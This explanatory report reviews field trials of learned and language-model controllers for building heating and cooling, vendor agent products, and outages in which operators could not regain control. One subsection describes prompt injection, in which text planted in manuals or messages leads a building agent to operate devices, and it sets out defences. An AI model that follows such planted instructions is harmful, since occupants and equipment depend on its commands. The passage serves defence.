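Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021 in one of its data-centre regions. Meta trained the controller in a simulator, and it directly sets the airflow into the server halls. On average, the supply fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water, and Meta says temperatures stayed within their specified range throughout. Fan power rises steeply with speed, so a 20% energy saving requires only about 7% less air.

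Other developers avoid both simulators and experiments on live equipment by training on past records, which is called offline reinforcement learning. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. The operator let the controllers run four air-cooling units in each room, then six, then all ten or eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the units' energy use relative to the servers' was 14% to 21% lower than under conventional control, and the team saw no breach of the 25°C limit for air entering the servers.

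That saving covers only the units inside the rooms, not the chillers that supply them. In one room the units drew about 24 kilowatts under conventional control and 20 under the learned controller, while the servers drew about 550. The main table also compares conventional control on two days in May with full learned control between September and November. In a fairer test, four units ran under the learned controller for 14 days and under conventional control for the next 14, and the learned controller was again more efficient at every server load.

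Zhan and colleagues enforced the temperature limit only through a penalty in the reward, and they acknowledge that this may not ensure safety in some conditions. On their test rig, which had 22 servers and a stricter 22°C limit, two rival learned controllers kept energy use low by letting the air get too warm. The team's controller stayed within the limit. Making its penalty five or ten times heavier hardly changed its energy use, which suggests the original weight was already high enough for those six-hour runs. A company that employed four of the researchers helped to fund the work.

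In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues measured a saving of 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.4%) compared with ordinary thermostat operation two winters earlier. Much of the saving came from keeping the house colder, at an average of 18.3°C instead of 19.9°C. After adjusting for this difference, the saving was 8.0%. Occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the house was cold and the controller had barely begun to adapt. The other two came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time of day, so even a controller that met its target perfectly would have led to these complaints.

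| Trial | Length | Comparison | Reported saving | Limits and interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao: Google data centres | About 9 months of results | Past performance | 12%, rising to about 30% | No counts |
| Luo and colleagues: two chiller plants | 3 months each | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% | Some breaches, at a rate like the rules'; some hand-backs, no count |
| Meta: one data-centre region | From 2021 | Original BMS control | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | No temperature breaches |
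| Zhan and colleagues: two server rooms | Over 2,000 hours | Conventional control in other periods | 14% to 21% of room-unit energy | No breaches; no count of takeovers |
| Mulayim and colleagues: one house | 1 month | Ordinary thermostat, earlier winter | 20.9%, or 8.0% after allowing for a colder house | 3 discomfort reports, 5 interruptions |

### What went wrong in the field

Faulty sensors caused trouble early. Luo and colleagues found readings that were missing, stuck, physically implausible or in the wrong units, and a chiller whose own sensor read 2°F (about 1°C) higher than the main sensor on the shared pipe. The controller learned to allow for the difference. When the main limit was 45°F, it set the chiller to 47°F, and the main sensor read 45°F. This saves energy if the main sensor is right. If the main sensor has drifted, the water is too warm even though the logged temperatures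 are all within the limit. Recalibrating a sensor can also cause problems, because the controller's learned correction becomes wrong once the sensor is fixed.

Training on past records can also leave a controller unable to predict the effects of its own commands. The conventional rules at the chiller plants had kept many settings the same throughout, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone. Their average error was low, but they were useless for choosing between commands. The team discovered this by testing the networks against relationships that engineers already knew, for example that two chillers use more energy than one at low load and less at high load. The team then reduced the number of inputs and trained only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the conventional rules.

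The Indiana controller had a similar gap. Its training records came mostly from weeks with a constant setpoint, and during the trial its model drifted until it predicted that sunshine would cool the house. The controller still saved energy, since its model could still be right about the heat pump, but relying on it in a sunny spring week would be risky. Measuring how much several networks' predictions differ, as Luo and colleagues did, catches some unfamiliar conditions but can miss others, because ten networks trained on the same records may all make the same error.

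Local control loops can keep equipment from following a controller's plan. The controller in Indiana calculated how much power the heat pump should use, but it could only send the thermostat a temperature setting, rounded to the nearest half degree, and the power used sometimes differed a great deal from the plan. During the trial at the chiller plants, programmers made several changes to the software that turned the controller's outputs into equipment commands, so the same output could have a different effect from one month to the next.

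Smoothing a controller's commands also delays its response. Zhan and colleagues averaged each new command with the previous four to keep the equipment steady. With one command every five minutes, a sudden change takes 20 minutes to take full effect. That delay is harmless while server loads drift up and down, but far too long when a hall has lost its cooling, so something other than the learned controller has to provide the fast response.

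Lost connections were the most common failure. Faults in outside data services or measuring equipment interrupted the Indiana trial five times and stopped it for a total of about seven days. Each fault took between half a day and two days of work to fix. Mulayim and colleagues describe a comparison of controllers in a commercial test building, where failures often came from communication errors rather than the algorithms.

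A controller explores by deliberately trying commands whose effects are uncertain, so that it can learn what is missing from its records. Luo and colleagues let their controller explore in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, but only with commands that it predicted would stay within the limits. This protection depended on the accuracy of the predictions, which are weakest for commands that have seldom been used on the plant. Meta explored in a simulator, while Zhan and colleagues did no exploration on the live equipment. The Indiana controller did not explore deliberately either, but it learned while running the building, from a poor starting point, and the occupants were cold on the second day.

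### Simulated savings and measured ones

Most published results for learned controllers come from simulations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of reinforcement-learning studies included a test in a real building. Evidence from homes is even more limited. Before their own trial, Mulayim and colleagues could find only 43 days of peer-reviewed field tests in homes, spread over four studies. One of those studies, a five-day test in Tennessee, measured savings against a simulated baseline, so its result depends partly on simulation.

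Simulations are useful for finding out what a reward encourages, because researchers can rerun the same fortnight with twelve different weights without making occupants uncomfortable. They are less reliable for predicting savings. Liebeskind and colleagues gave their controllers exact forecasts, but real forecasts contain errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) warns that simplified assumptions about occupancy or load inflate simulated performance, and cites a case in which a controller's performance fell in the field as conditions changed.

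Simulation can still be a sensible first stage. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes testing a controller next on a small physical rig and then in "shadow mode", where it reads live data but only logs its commands. It would then control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode would expose bad sensor data and absurd commands at no risk, but it cannot show how the building would respond to the commands, since the building never receives them.

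### What short trials cannot show about rare failures

Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours without a temperature breach is one of the better safety records in this field. If breaches occur at random and at a constant rate, this record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 13 a year. Showing that a room has fewer than one breach a year would take about three years without a breach, and showing fewer than one a decade would take about thirty. A company with thirty similar rooms could collect thirty years' worth of evidence in one year, but only if it counted every breach and published the total.

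More hours of testing in mild weather would add little evidence about the failures owners fear most, which tend to come with unusual events such as a record heatwave, a dip in the mains supply, or a chiller failing while another is dismantled. The Luo trials ran mostly as summer turned to autumn, and the controller's advantage was smallest in hot weather with high demand, when the machines were near full capacity and there was little room to adjust them.

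Developers also modify controllers while testing them. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day and fixed software faults during the trial, which may partly explain why its savings improved over time.

Some steps that make an energy comparison fair also discard evidence about safety. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover from their savings figures, and Mulayim and colleagues excluded days with communication faults. Both choices are right for measuring energy, but an owner would learn whether the fallback works from the hours around a handover or a lost connection. A trial report could describe those hours separately, giving the cause of each interruption, who or what noticed it, and how long the building took to settle.

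Owners can stage rare failures instead of waiting for them. With staff standing by and the conventional controls ready, they can disconnect the learned controller from the network, freeze one of its sensor readings, or switch it off on a hot afternoon, and time what happens next. No test of this kind is reported for any of the five trials in the table.

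## Tests and early deployments of language-model agents in buildings

There is much less evidence on language-model agents than on learned controllers, which have run real chillers and fans for months at a time. Researchers have tested most of the agents on recorded data or in simulators, and in the main trial in a real office, people entered every setting by hand. Manufacturers are moving faster than the published research, and in October 2026 Honeywell launched a platform of AI agents for whole buildings.

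### Published studies up to March 2026

In their September 2026 review, Neubauer and colleagues graded 66 studies by how close each system was to everyday use. They judged none ready for adoption. They rated three "near-term", meaning the system had worked in its intended role but needed more field testing or integration work, and placed the other 63 at the research stage. The four pilot studies cover three deployments, because two describe the same office, and none of the four reported sustained operation.

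Two of the three near-term studies are about that office, where people entered the settings. The third is about software that extracts information from the documents of 13 buildings. No model operated equipment by itself in any of the three. Jia and colleagues piloted a system that let people query a building's sensors in ordinary language, but the reviewers did not give it a good grade. Its model could take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which they judged too few for practical use.

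Neubauer and colleagues also sorted the studies by four "responsibility boundaries". In two of these, the model acts without approval, in low-risk roles in one and high-risk roles in the other. In another, a person acts on the model's advice. In the last, a person reviews something the model has produced, such as a control program, before anyone uses it.

Reviewing a control program is much harder than deciding whether to act on advice, although it looks almost as safe. An engineer can judge a proposed water temperature of 60°C at a glance but might need an hour to read two hundred lines of control code, and a mistake in the code may have no effect until the coldest night of the year. Risk also depends on the building, since a 15°C setpoint that is a nuisance in an office is dangerous in a care home.

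The review's search covered peer-reviewed work in English indexed in the Scopus database by 31 March 2026. It left out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, where new agents often appear first, and it may have missed failed deployments that nobody wrote up. One person did all the grading. Members of the review team disclosed that they had co-written two of the 66 studies, including the one about building documents. The grades are a fair summary of what academics had published by early 2026, but they cannot show how well newer products work.

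### A winter in a Yokohama office

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest field evidence so far. In early 2024, a team from Mitsubishi Electric and the Matsuo Institute tested GPT-4 in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, Japan. The room had seven heating and cooling units, and about 19 people worked there on an average day.

Every two hours during the working day, software compiled a description of the office. It included the temperature near each unit, the current setpoints, each unit's estimated power use, the weather, and workers' ratings of their comfort from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It also included the day's earlier settings and their results. The model then proposed a setpoint for each unit or proposed switching it off. In one version of the system, a second model also described a map of where people were sitting and which areas were warm.

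The model had no connection to the equipment. The software ran each request ten times and took the most frequent answer, which people checked and entered at the thermostats by hand. The model's instructions gave a permitted range, such as 18°C to 26°C, but nothing enforced it, so the people checking and entering the settings were the real safeguard.

Electricity use fell by 47.9% with the language model alone and by 35.0% with the map added, compared with a fixed setpoint of 23°C. Comfort ratings improved by about 26% with both versions. The savings remained large after the team adjusted for outdoor temperature and the number of people present.

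These figures come from a short trial against a baseline that was easy to beat. The language model alone ran on 13 days, and the published averages imply that the fixed setpoint ran on only about five. The model could choose lower temperatures and switch units off, which the fixed setpoint could not. A simple rule that lowered the setpoint and switched off units in warm areas might have saved much of the same energy. Sawada and colleagues think that switching off unneeded units probably contributed a good deal to the savings.

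In the trial, the version without the map could also switch off the heating in an occupied area when nobody there sent a comfort rating, a mistake that a conventional thermostat would not make. The version with the map kept the heating on in one such area because its input showed that people were sitting there. An owner who relies on complaints to keep an agent in check may miss this kind of failure, because people who are busy, in a meeting or polite may not complain.

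### Household requests and hybrid controllers

He and Jazizadeh (2025), in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents*, built a prototype agent for homes that answers questions about energy and manages connected appliances. They tested it on 120 requests, using four sets of household energy data. It was accurate on 97% of tasks that involved memory, 86% of device-control requests, 77% of energy analyses, 74% of scheduling and automation requests, and 49% of cost estimates.

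With 86% accuracy on device requests, the agent gets about one in seven wrong. Its scheduling accuracy is lower, and scheduling errors would probably be more worrying even at the same rate. Someone who asks for the bedroom heater and gets the kitchen light will notice at once, but a wrong schedule may take effect at 3 a.m., while the occupants are asleep. He and Jazizadeh scored the agent's responses, but an owner who connected such an agent to real appliances would need a separate check to catch the wrong ones.

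Other researchers have built hybrids, in which a language model guides a conventional or learned controller that runs the equipment. Neubauer and colleagues describe several, including one by Liang and colleagues in which the language model proposes tuning values for a model predictive controller. This controller uses a physical model of the building to predict the effects of possible commands and picks the best one. The language model sends nothing to the equipment, and the controller enforces its own constraints. Liang and colleagues tested the hybrid in a one-week simulation, where each proposal cost one to three US cents.

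The protection such a design gives depends on which values the model may tune. In the earlier example of an office with a comfort penalty, lowering the weight on discomfort from 2 to 0.5 changed the best choice from holding 20°C to not heating at all. A language model that could adjust only that weight could still leave everyone at 15°C. A minimum temperature that the model cannot change would prevent this.

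Hu and colleagues used the language model earlier in the process, to design conventional controllers from a structured description of the building's equipment. They tested these controllers in a simulator and found that they performed about as well as manually designed ones. This approach has a safety advantage because a conventional controller gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can test it before installing it.

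A language model can also choose which tool to use. Liu and colleagues built a system that passes people's comfort requests to either a statistical model or a learned controller. It called the right function 95% of the time, but the team had not connected it to live sensors. Another team, also led by a Liu, used a language model to help control a large hospital's chillers and saved 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy. Neubauer and colleagues found that this evaluation took place in a simulator calibrated to the plant, although the developers had called it a field study. Bad commands therefore could not have affected patients.

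Some researchers have removed the conventional controller. Ko and Jain's system looks up engineering knowledge, chooses cooling setpoints and applies them directly, though only in a simulated office. The case for doing this in a real building is weak so far. Sawada and colleagues cite a simulation in which ChatGPT cut energy use by 16.8% and a learned controller cut it by 24.1%, and another in which GPT-4 roughly matched learned controllers but did worse than model predictive control. Those tests used models from 2023, and current models would probably do better. But a building that already has a good controller may gain more from a language model that explains and helps tune that controller.

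### How language-model agents go wrong

Neubauer and colleagues list six recurring failure modes. The first is brittle reasoning, where answers change from run to run or are right for the wrong reason. The others are hidden errors in code the language model writes, models of buildings that run but are wrong, convincing explanations that do not match the real cause, responses too slow for control, and dependence on a vendor's language model. They treat hidden instructions in text as a separate security problem.

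#### Different answers to the same question

Before the Yokohama trial, Sawada and colleagues asked GPT-4 to cool four imaginary rooms to 22°C. The model opened the cooling valve by 30% in the room at 19°C, 20% in the room at 23°C, 60% in the room at 25°C and 20% in the room at 20°C. The coldest room needed no cooling but got more than the room at 23°C. Only about 30% of the runs ranked the rooms consistently. In later tests with real office data, the proposed temperatures still varied by around 2°C between runs.

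Taking the most frequent of ten answers reduces this variation, but it improves accuracy only if the model is usually right. If there are two possible answers and the runs are independent, a model that is right 80% of the time will give the right answer in at least six of ten runs about 97% of the time. For a model that is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 17%, so taking the most frequent answer makes the system more consistently wrong. Repeated runs also multiply the cost and the delay.

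Sawada and colleagues found that they could get steady answers with fewer runs by asking the model to justify each temperature from the sensor data and the workers' feedback. With one of the models they tested, a single answer of this kind was within 0.5°C of the average of ten ordinary runs more than 90% of the time. This shows that the model's answers were consistent, but not that the temperature was right for the room.

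Neubauer and colleagues describe a model that Zhang and colleagues trained further on examples of faults in air handlers. Its accuracy rose from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but even when its answer was right, its explanation of what had caused the fault could be wrong. It also needed separate training for chillers and for variable air volume boxes, which an owner who saw only the accuracy figure might not realise.

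#### Invented and confused equipment points

A BMS may have thousands of points, meaning individual readings and commands, with names like "AHU3_SAT_SP" that follow no common standard. A language model can help decipher them. In a study by Ababsa and colleagues, a language-model system scored between 92% and 98% on labelling points in four test buildings. If a score of 95% means 95% of the labels are right, a building with 5,000 points would still have 250 wrong ones.

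Inventing a point is less dangerous than confusing two real ones, because a command to a point that does not exist will normally fail and produce an error. If the agent mixes up air handlers 3 and 8, the controller will accept a valid command for the wrong one, and the priority array will rank it like any other. A fixed list of points that the agent may write to, with limits for each, blocks invented points and keeps the agent away from critical equipment, but it cannot catch a mix-up between two points on the list. To catch that, someone has to check the labels against the equipment, for example by changing a setpoint slightly and seeing which fan responds.

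Giving the model access to manuals and equipment records reduces made-up statements but does not eliminate them. Chen and colleagues' assistant for chiller maintenance, also in the review, produced 31% fewer than a standard system that looked up documents, so more than two-thirds remained. The documents can also be wrong. If contractors replaced a chiller in 2019 but the manual on file is for the old one, a model that follows the manual will give bad advice supported by an accurate citation.

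#### Errors that pass from step to step

An agent that deals with a complaint about a cold room might identify the room, find the air handler that serves it, read the sensors, consult the manual, choose a setpoint and send it. If each of those six steps is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right

$$0.97^6 \approx 0.83$$

of the time, so about one complaint in six goes wrong somewhere. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, which improves the odds. But a later step can also make an early mistake harder to see. Once the agent has picked the wrong air handler, it will read that air handler's sensors, and everything it reports about them will be true.

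#### Delay

The agents in the review take from seconds to minutes per cycle. One system needed about two seconds for a step of chiller control, and another took five to 20 seconds to search building documents. A delay of minutes would hardly matter for the two-hourly setpoints in Yokohama, but delay matters more when conditions are changing fast. In a data hall warming by 2°C a minute, an agent that needs a minute to work through several steps will act on temperature readings that are 2°C too low. Many agents also rely on a model in a vendor's data centre, so an internet fault can extend a delay from seconds to hours. The fallback controller therefore has to work without the model.

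#### Convincing explanations

Operators often rely on an agent's explanation when they decide whether to approve its proposal. In the test with four imaginary rooms, Sawada and colleagues added a comfort rating from someone in the room at 19°C. The model now ranked the rooms correctly and sensibly advised the person to move somewhere warmer. But it still opened the cooling valve in the cold room by 10%, a mistake that someone who read only the advice would have missed.

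The team later asked three newer models to propose temperature settings for the same afternoon and to explain them with an equation. All three proposed the same settings, but their equations differed, with one prioritizing power savings and another comfort. The equations cannot all describe how those settings were chosen. An explanation is still useful if it includes facts that an operator can check, such as "the supply fan in zone 4 has drawn no current since 9 a.m."

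Neubauer and colleagues point to heat pumps as a likely source of bad explanations. The fault-diagnosis studies they reviewed covered mostly chillers and air handlers, and none covered heat pumps. A heat pump periodically reverses to melt ice off its outdoor coil, and a model that relies on examples from cooling equipment could persuasively describe this normal behaviour as a fault.

#### Models that change

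A vendor can update a model without telling the building's owner. When Sawada and colleagues gave their records from Yokohama to newer models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often proposed running units that GPT-4 had switched off. The team estimated that Claude's proposals would have used more energy than GPT-4's. Owners can fix the model version in the contract and repeat the acceptance tests before any change.

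#### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it may follow instructions that someone has planted in a document. This is called prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers publicly demonstrated that planted text could make a commercial AI assistant operate devices in a home. Building agents read manuals, work orders and messages from many people. Neubauer and colleagues found that few of the designs they reviewed checked where such text came from.

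Human approval is only a partial defence, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction also writes the summary that the approver reads. Limits outside the model are more dependable. If an agent has no permission to control an isolation room's fans, no text can make it stop them. It also makes sense to divide the work so that an agent that reads messages from outsiders cannot send commands.

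Neubauer and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for all language-model agents in buildings. Their minimum package includes trusted documents, human review of anything related to safety, fixed limits outside the model, a fallback or override that works without the model, full logs, and tests on the building's own data. They write that current prototypes lack constraint-enforcing software, fixed fallback controllers and independent sensor watchdogs. This slightly overstates the problem, since they also credit Liang's hybrid with enforced constraints and Hu's with a defined fallback.

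### Honeywell's Forge Cognition

Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition on 14 October 2026. It puts AI agents and digital twins (live software models of a building) on top of the systems that heat, cool, secure and power the building. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the product has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The company had not switched on the autonomous mode at launch. Its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expected people to stay in the loop for probably two to three years, after which customers would decide when to change.

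At launch, Honeywell's agents advised operators, who made the decisions. Honeywell's publicity suggests more autonomy. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes agents that help operators to "autonomously coordinate actions across supported existing systems", and the software may well be capable of this. Venkatarayalu also said that he would not deploy the agents without Honeywell's control system. With that system in place, the conventional controllers would keep running if an operator turned the agents off.

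The pilot is at Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters in California, which covers about 750,000 square feet (70,000 square metres). The two companies agreed on five performance targets and tracked about 900 pieces of equipment. Nvidia is both the customer and a supplier of the technology, and the companies reported all the results themselves.

The first target was false alarms. Venkatarayalu said 90% to 95% of the alarms in Voyager's security and access-control system were false, and eight or nine people per shift spent their time clearing them. Honeywell trained one of Nvidia's language models on Honeywell's engineering knowledge to separate real alarms from false ones. Honeywell reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts, but this figure is for the BMS and does not show how far false security alarms fell.

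Honeywell's 90% figure also leaves out how many useful alerts the software discarded, which matters more for safety. Honeywell could find out, because the platform lets operators open each alarm the software has classified and mark whether they agree. A published count of those disagreements would be better evidence than the 90% figure.

The second target was energy. The companies have identified savings of close to 10% but have not yet achieved them. The agents broke down the utility bill by floor, zone and time of day, and found that the heating ran to a standard of about 58°F (14°C) all year, even when it was warmer outside. An engineer could correct this with an ordinary rule that stops the heating above a chosen outdoor temperature. The agents needed no authority over the equipment to find the problem.

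Venkatarayalu says autonomy must wait because models are not yet accurate enough. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*, quotes him as saying that customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while the leading models "could be at 85%". These are an executive's round numbers, and a model's accuracy depends heavily on the task. If an agent made one decision a day for each of Voyager's 900 pieces of equipment, 85% accuracy would mean 135 wrong decisions a day, while 99.9999% would mean about one every three years. Better models will narrow that gap, as will fixed limits that stop wrong decisions from reaching the equipment.

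### Agents for doors and fire systems

In November 2026 Honeywell announced more AI products, including some for security and fire safety. Eco News' *Honeywell Technologies unveils new EBI, fire and life safety and security innovations* (2026) describes EBI One, a command-and-control platform that uses Forge Cognition to "inform operator actions". The platform lets operators talk to the building and helps them with alarms. It builds on an older Honeywell product that more than 30,000 buildings have used, so agents of this kind could spread quickly.

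For access control, Honeywell plans to release the LenelS2 Adaptive Intelligence Suite in 2027, starting with customers of its OnGuard system. The suite will rank alarms, add context to them, detect unusual activity, write reports in response to plain-language questions and guide staff through their response. These functions all advise a person, and none requires the software to be able to unlock doors.

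An agent that only advises can still do harm in a security control room. Suppose a door alarm at a pharmacy store has been false 40 times because of a loose contact. An agent that has learned this pattern may rank the 41st alarm last, and the guard may not look at it until morning. The owner can reduce this risk by repairing the contact and keeping the alarms for a few critical doors out of the ranking.

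An agent that could operate doors would need much stricter limits. "Let the delivery driver in" is an easy request for a person at the front desk, who can see the driver. An agent would have to work out which door and which driver the speaker means, and whether the speaker has the authority to ask. Locking doors is riskier still, since people may need them to escape. Exit-door codes require a release that works regardless of commands from the access-control software, and an agent should never be able to disable it.

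The fire products that Eco News lists also inform people. One monitors low levels of carbon monoxide. Another, Incident Command, shows emergency responders live conditions in the building, where their units are and which procedures to follow. A third is a smoke detector that distinguishes fire from steam, dust and mist to reduce false alarms. The detector is not a language-model agent, but its mistakes could matter more than those of an agent that only advises. If it mistook smoke for steam, the interlocks that depend on its signal would not act until another detector or a person raised the alarm.

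Honeywell Technologies' *EBI Powered by Forge Cognition* describes a single platform for building management, fire safety, security and other companies' systems. A shared screen can help an operator see that a smoke alarm, a stopped fan and an open door belong to one event. But a permission setting may be all that prevents an agent on the platform from controlling the doors. Before connecting an agent, an owner should find out which account it uses and what that account can command. The simplest test is to ask the agent to unlock a spare door and confirm that the door controller refuses.

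## Accident and outage reports in which people could not take control

In the best-documented cases where people tried and failed to take over a building system, conventional automation, not AI, controlled the equipment. These cases show how a takeover can fail, but not how often AI agents would make one necessary. They are relevant to AI because an operator who wants to stop an agent will rely on the same kinds of switches, keys and fallback controls.

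### Tokyo, 2019: a frozen control system

At 12:36 p.m. on 23 August 2019, overheated servers began to shut down in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Tokyo. AWS (2019) traced the overheating to the system that controls and optimises the cooling. That system ran on several host computers so that it could keep working if one failed.

Just before the servers overheated, the control system was moving its work from one of its hosts to another, a process called failover. During a failover, it has to exchange data with the chillers, fans and temperature sensors so that the new host has the current state of the plant. A bug in another company's software made this exchange excessive, and the control system stopped responding.

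AWS had designed the cooling equipment to run at its maximum if the control system failed, until control returned. It did so in most of the data centre but shut down in a small part of the building. Staff then tried the second protection, a "purge" mode that bypasses the control system and quickly blows out hot air, but that also failed in the affected areas.

By this time the staff could see very little of what the cooling plant was doing, because they normally monitored it through the system that had frozen. They had to inspect each affected piece of equipment, reset it and set it to maximum cooling by hand. While doing this, they found that some of the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that ran the air handlers, had also frozen. Cooling returned at 3:21 p.m., and most of the servers had recovered by 6:30 p.m., but some servers were too badly damaged to use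 again.

Both protections failed together because the PLCs had frozen. Purge mode bypassed the central control system, but its commands still went through the PLCs, as did the automatic switch to maximum cooling. This was a common-cause failure, and a drawing of only the central system would not have revealed it. An owner who wants a dependable way to override an AI agent should trace the override all the way to the motor and list every device it passes through.

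AWS disabled the type of failover that had triggered the bug and trained local staff to recognise and reset a frozen system. It also began changing the affected air handlers so that purge mode would bypass the PLCs completely, as it already did in the company's newest designs. This last change is probably the most valuable, because it works even if the PLCs freeze for some other reason. When AWS published its summary, it was still working with its suppliers to find out exactly why the PLCs had frozen.

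The spare hosts were meant to make the control system more reliable, but switching between them triggered the failure. ASHRAE's *Data Center Controls Reliability* warns that duplicate controllers can reduce reliability because they add complexity and more parts that can fail. A similar problem could arise when an AI agent restarts and rereads thousands of points at once to determine the building's current state. Owners can limit how fast an agent may read from the plant, and can restart it deliberately during commissioning to test whether the older controllers can handle the load.

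### Frankfurt, 2021: a building nobody could enter

On 10 June 2021, a control-system failure disabled several air handlers at an AWS data centre in Frankfurt. AWS told customers in status updates that the temperature then rose until servers and network equipment switched off. It said operators would normally have restored the cooling before customers noticed, but a fire-suppression system in part of the building released a chemical that removes oxygen from the air, so everyone had to leave.

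There was no fire, but engineers could not go back into the building until the fire brigade had inspected it and the air was breathable again. While AWS investigated why the suppression system had discharged, it kept the system off and used other fire protection.

Keeping the engineers out was the right decision, since air without enough oxygen can kill within minutes. One remedy would be a way to restart the air handlers from outside, such as a panel in another room, but this could be dangerous after a real fire because the fans might clear away the suppressant or feed the flames. Someone has to establish whether there is a fire before overriding anything, and in Frankfurt the fire brigade had to come and check.

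The last protection was the servers' thermal cut-out, which worked without an operator. It interrupted customers' work but limited the damage. A hospital isolation room has no equivalent, because the patient still needs ventilation when the fans fail. If an AI agent controls such ventilation, the owner needs a plan for moving patients as well as for regaining control.

### Near Sydney, 2023: five chillers and three people

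In August 2023, a brief dip in mains voltage stopped most of the cooling for two halls in a Microsoft data centre near Sydney. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out* reports that the halls had seven chillers, five running and two on standby. All five running chillers faulted, and only one standby unit worked.

Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) gives the timeline, shown here in Sydney time.

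| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August, 6:41 p.m. | Voltage dips on the mains supply |
| 6:43 p.m. | Five chillers fail to restart |
| 8:30 p.m. | Monitors alert the storage and database teams to failures |
| 9:15 p.m. | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 9:34 p.m. | Shutdown of equipment in the two halls |
| 31 August, 6:29 a.m. | All but two of the database servers have recovered |

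The staff on site followed their written emergency procedure, but it did not bring the five chillers back. By the time they tried to restart the chillers by hand, the water in the cooling loop was too warm for them to start, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*. Interlocks like this usually protect the compressor from overload. This one may have been sensible for each chiller, but it meant that the staff had to restart them before the water got too warm. After that, they first had to shut down servers to reduce the heat.

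Microsoft had only three people on site that night and acknowledged that this was too few to restart the chillers in time on such a large campus. As a rough illustration, if the water passed its temperature limit after 30 minutes and each restart took two people 15 minutes, a team of three could form one pair and restart two chillers in time, while a team of seven could form three pairs and restart six.

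Shedding some of the load early would also have given them more time. If the halls needed all five chillers and had only one working, a fifth of the heat was being removed and four-fifths was building up. Had Microsoft immediately shut down half of the servers, the buildup would have fallen to about three-tenths of the original load, and the halls would have warmed at less than half the speed. But the storage and database teams got their first alerts almost two hours after the chillers stopped. An alarm from the cooling plant should go straight to whoever can reduce the load, whether a person or an AI agent that schedules computing work.

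Accounts of the final shutdown differ slightly. Brent Ozar's timeline records a decision to shut down the two halls. Microsoft said, in a statement quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*, that thermal warnings from the equipment triggered the shutdown "by design". The warnings may have prompted a human decision, but an owner with a similar system should know whether its shutdown is automatic or needs someone to order it, because an automatic shutdown still works when three people are busy at the chillers.

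After the outage, Microsoft increased the night team from three people to seven. DCD's *Staffing levels* quotes the company's explanation that the extra technicians would be ready to restart chillers manually until it had changed the chiller management system to prevent restart failures. Microsoft's plan to rely on better automation in the long run supports DoD's rule against relying on an operator to start backup equipment. It is also an argument for some uses of AI, since software that could restart five chillers in the right order within a few minutes would have been very useful that evening.

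The staffing lesson still applies to buildings with AI agents. After an agent has run a plant well for two years, the owner has a good reason to cut the night shift, and the savings are easy to count. The shortage of staff becomes apparent only when several machines stop together and people have to go to them. An owner should therefore set the minimum team by how many machines one event could stop and how quickly each would need a manual restart, not by the workload on an ordinary night.

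### Grenfell Tower, 2017: a switch that did not work

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. One of the first firefighters to arrive put a key into a control switch on the ground floor to take over the lifts. Apps explains in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 44* that the switch should have sent both lifts to the ground floor and put one of them under the firefighters' manual control, but it did neither.

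The firefighter told the public inquiry that the key seemed to "hit some kind of stop", Inside Housing reported. The lifts stayed in ordinary service, so residents could still call them. Three people are believed to have died after the lift they were in stopped at the 10th floor and filled with smoke.

Lane, a fire engineer, found in evidence to the inquiry (*Report of Dr Barbara Lane*) that a second switch, on the second floor, was not connected. Lane considered the ground-floor switch mechanism defective and concluded that the lifts had received no recall signal. Howkins, a lift expert, gave the inquiry three possible reasons for the failure but did not choose between them.

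The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded on the weight of the evidence that nobody had regularly tested the switch. LEIA's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 report*, a commentary from the British lift industry's trade association, adds that the keys may also be a problem. Firefighters use "drop keys", which have a hinged tip, and the inquiry heard that these keys vary so much in size that some cannot turn the switch. The inquiry's only recommendation specifically about lifts was that the government urgently seek advice on how widespread this problem is.

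Regular tests would greatly reduce the chance of finding a dead switch during a fire. Suppose a switch develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average. If nobody tests it for ten years, the probability that it has failed by then is

$$1 - e^{-10/20} \approx 0.39$$

or about 39%. If someone tests it every month and repairs it at once, it will be out of action only about 0.2% of the time. The inquiry's first report had already recommended regular checks, and regulations for England made them a legal duty in 2022. LEIA suggests that anyone who maintains or examines such lifts should add the switch to their schedule and record the result.

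A test can still give false reassurance if the tester uses a different key. A caretaker whose key fits well could pass the switch every month even if the fire brigade's key would not turn it. Similarly, if the vendor's engineer tests an override for an AI agent from an administrator's account, the test does not show that the night guard can use it with their own password and from their own screen.

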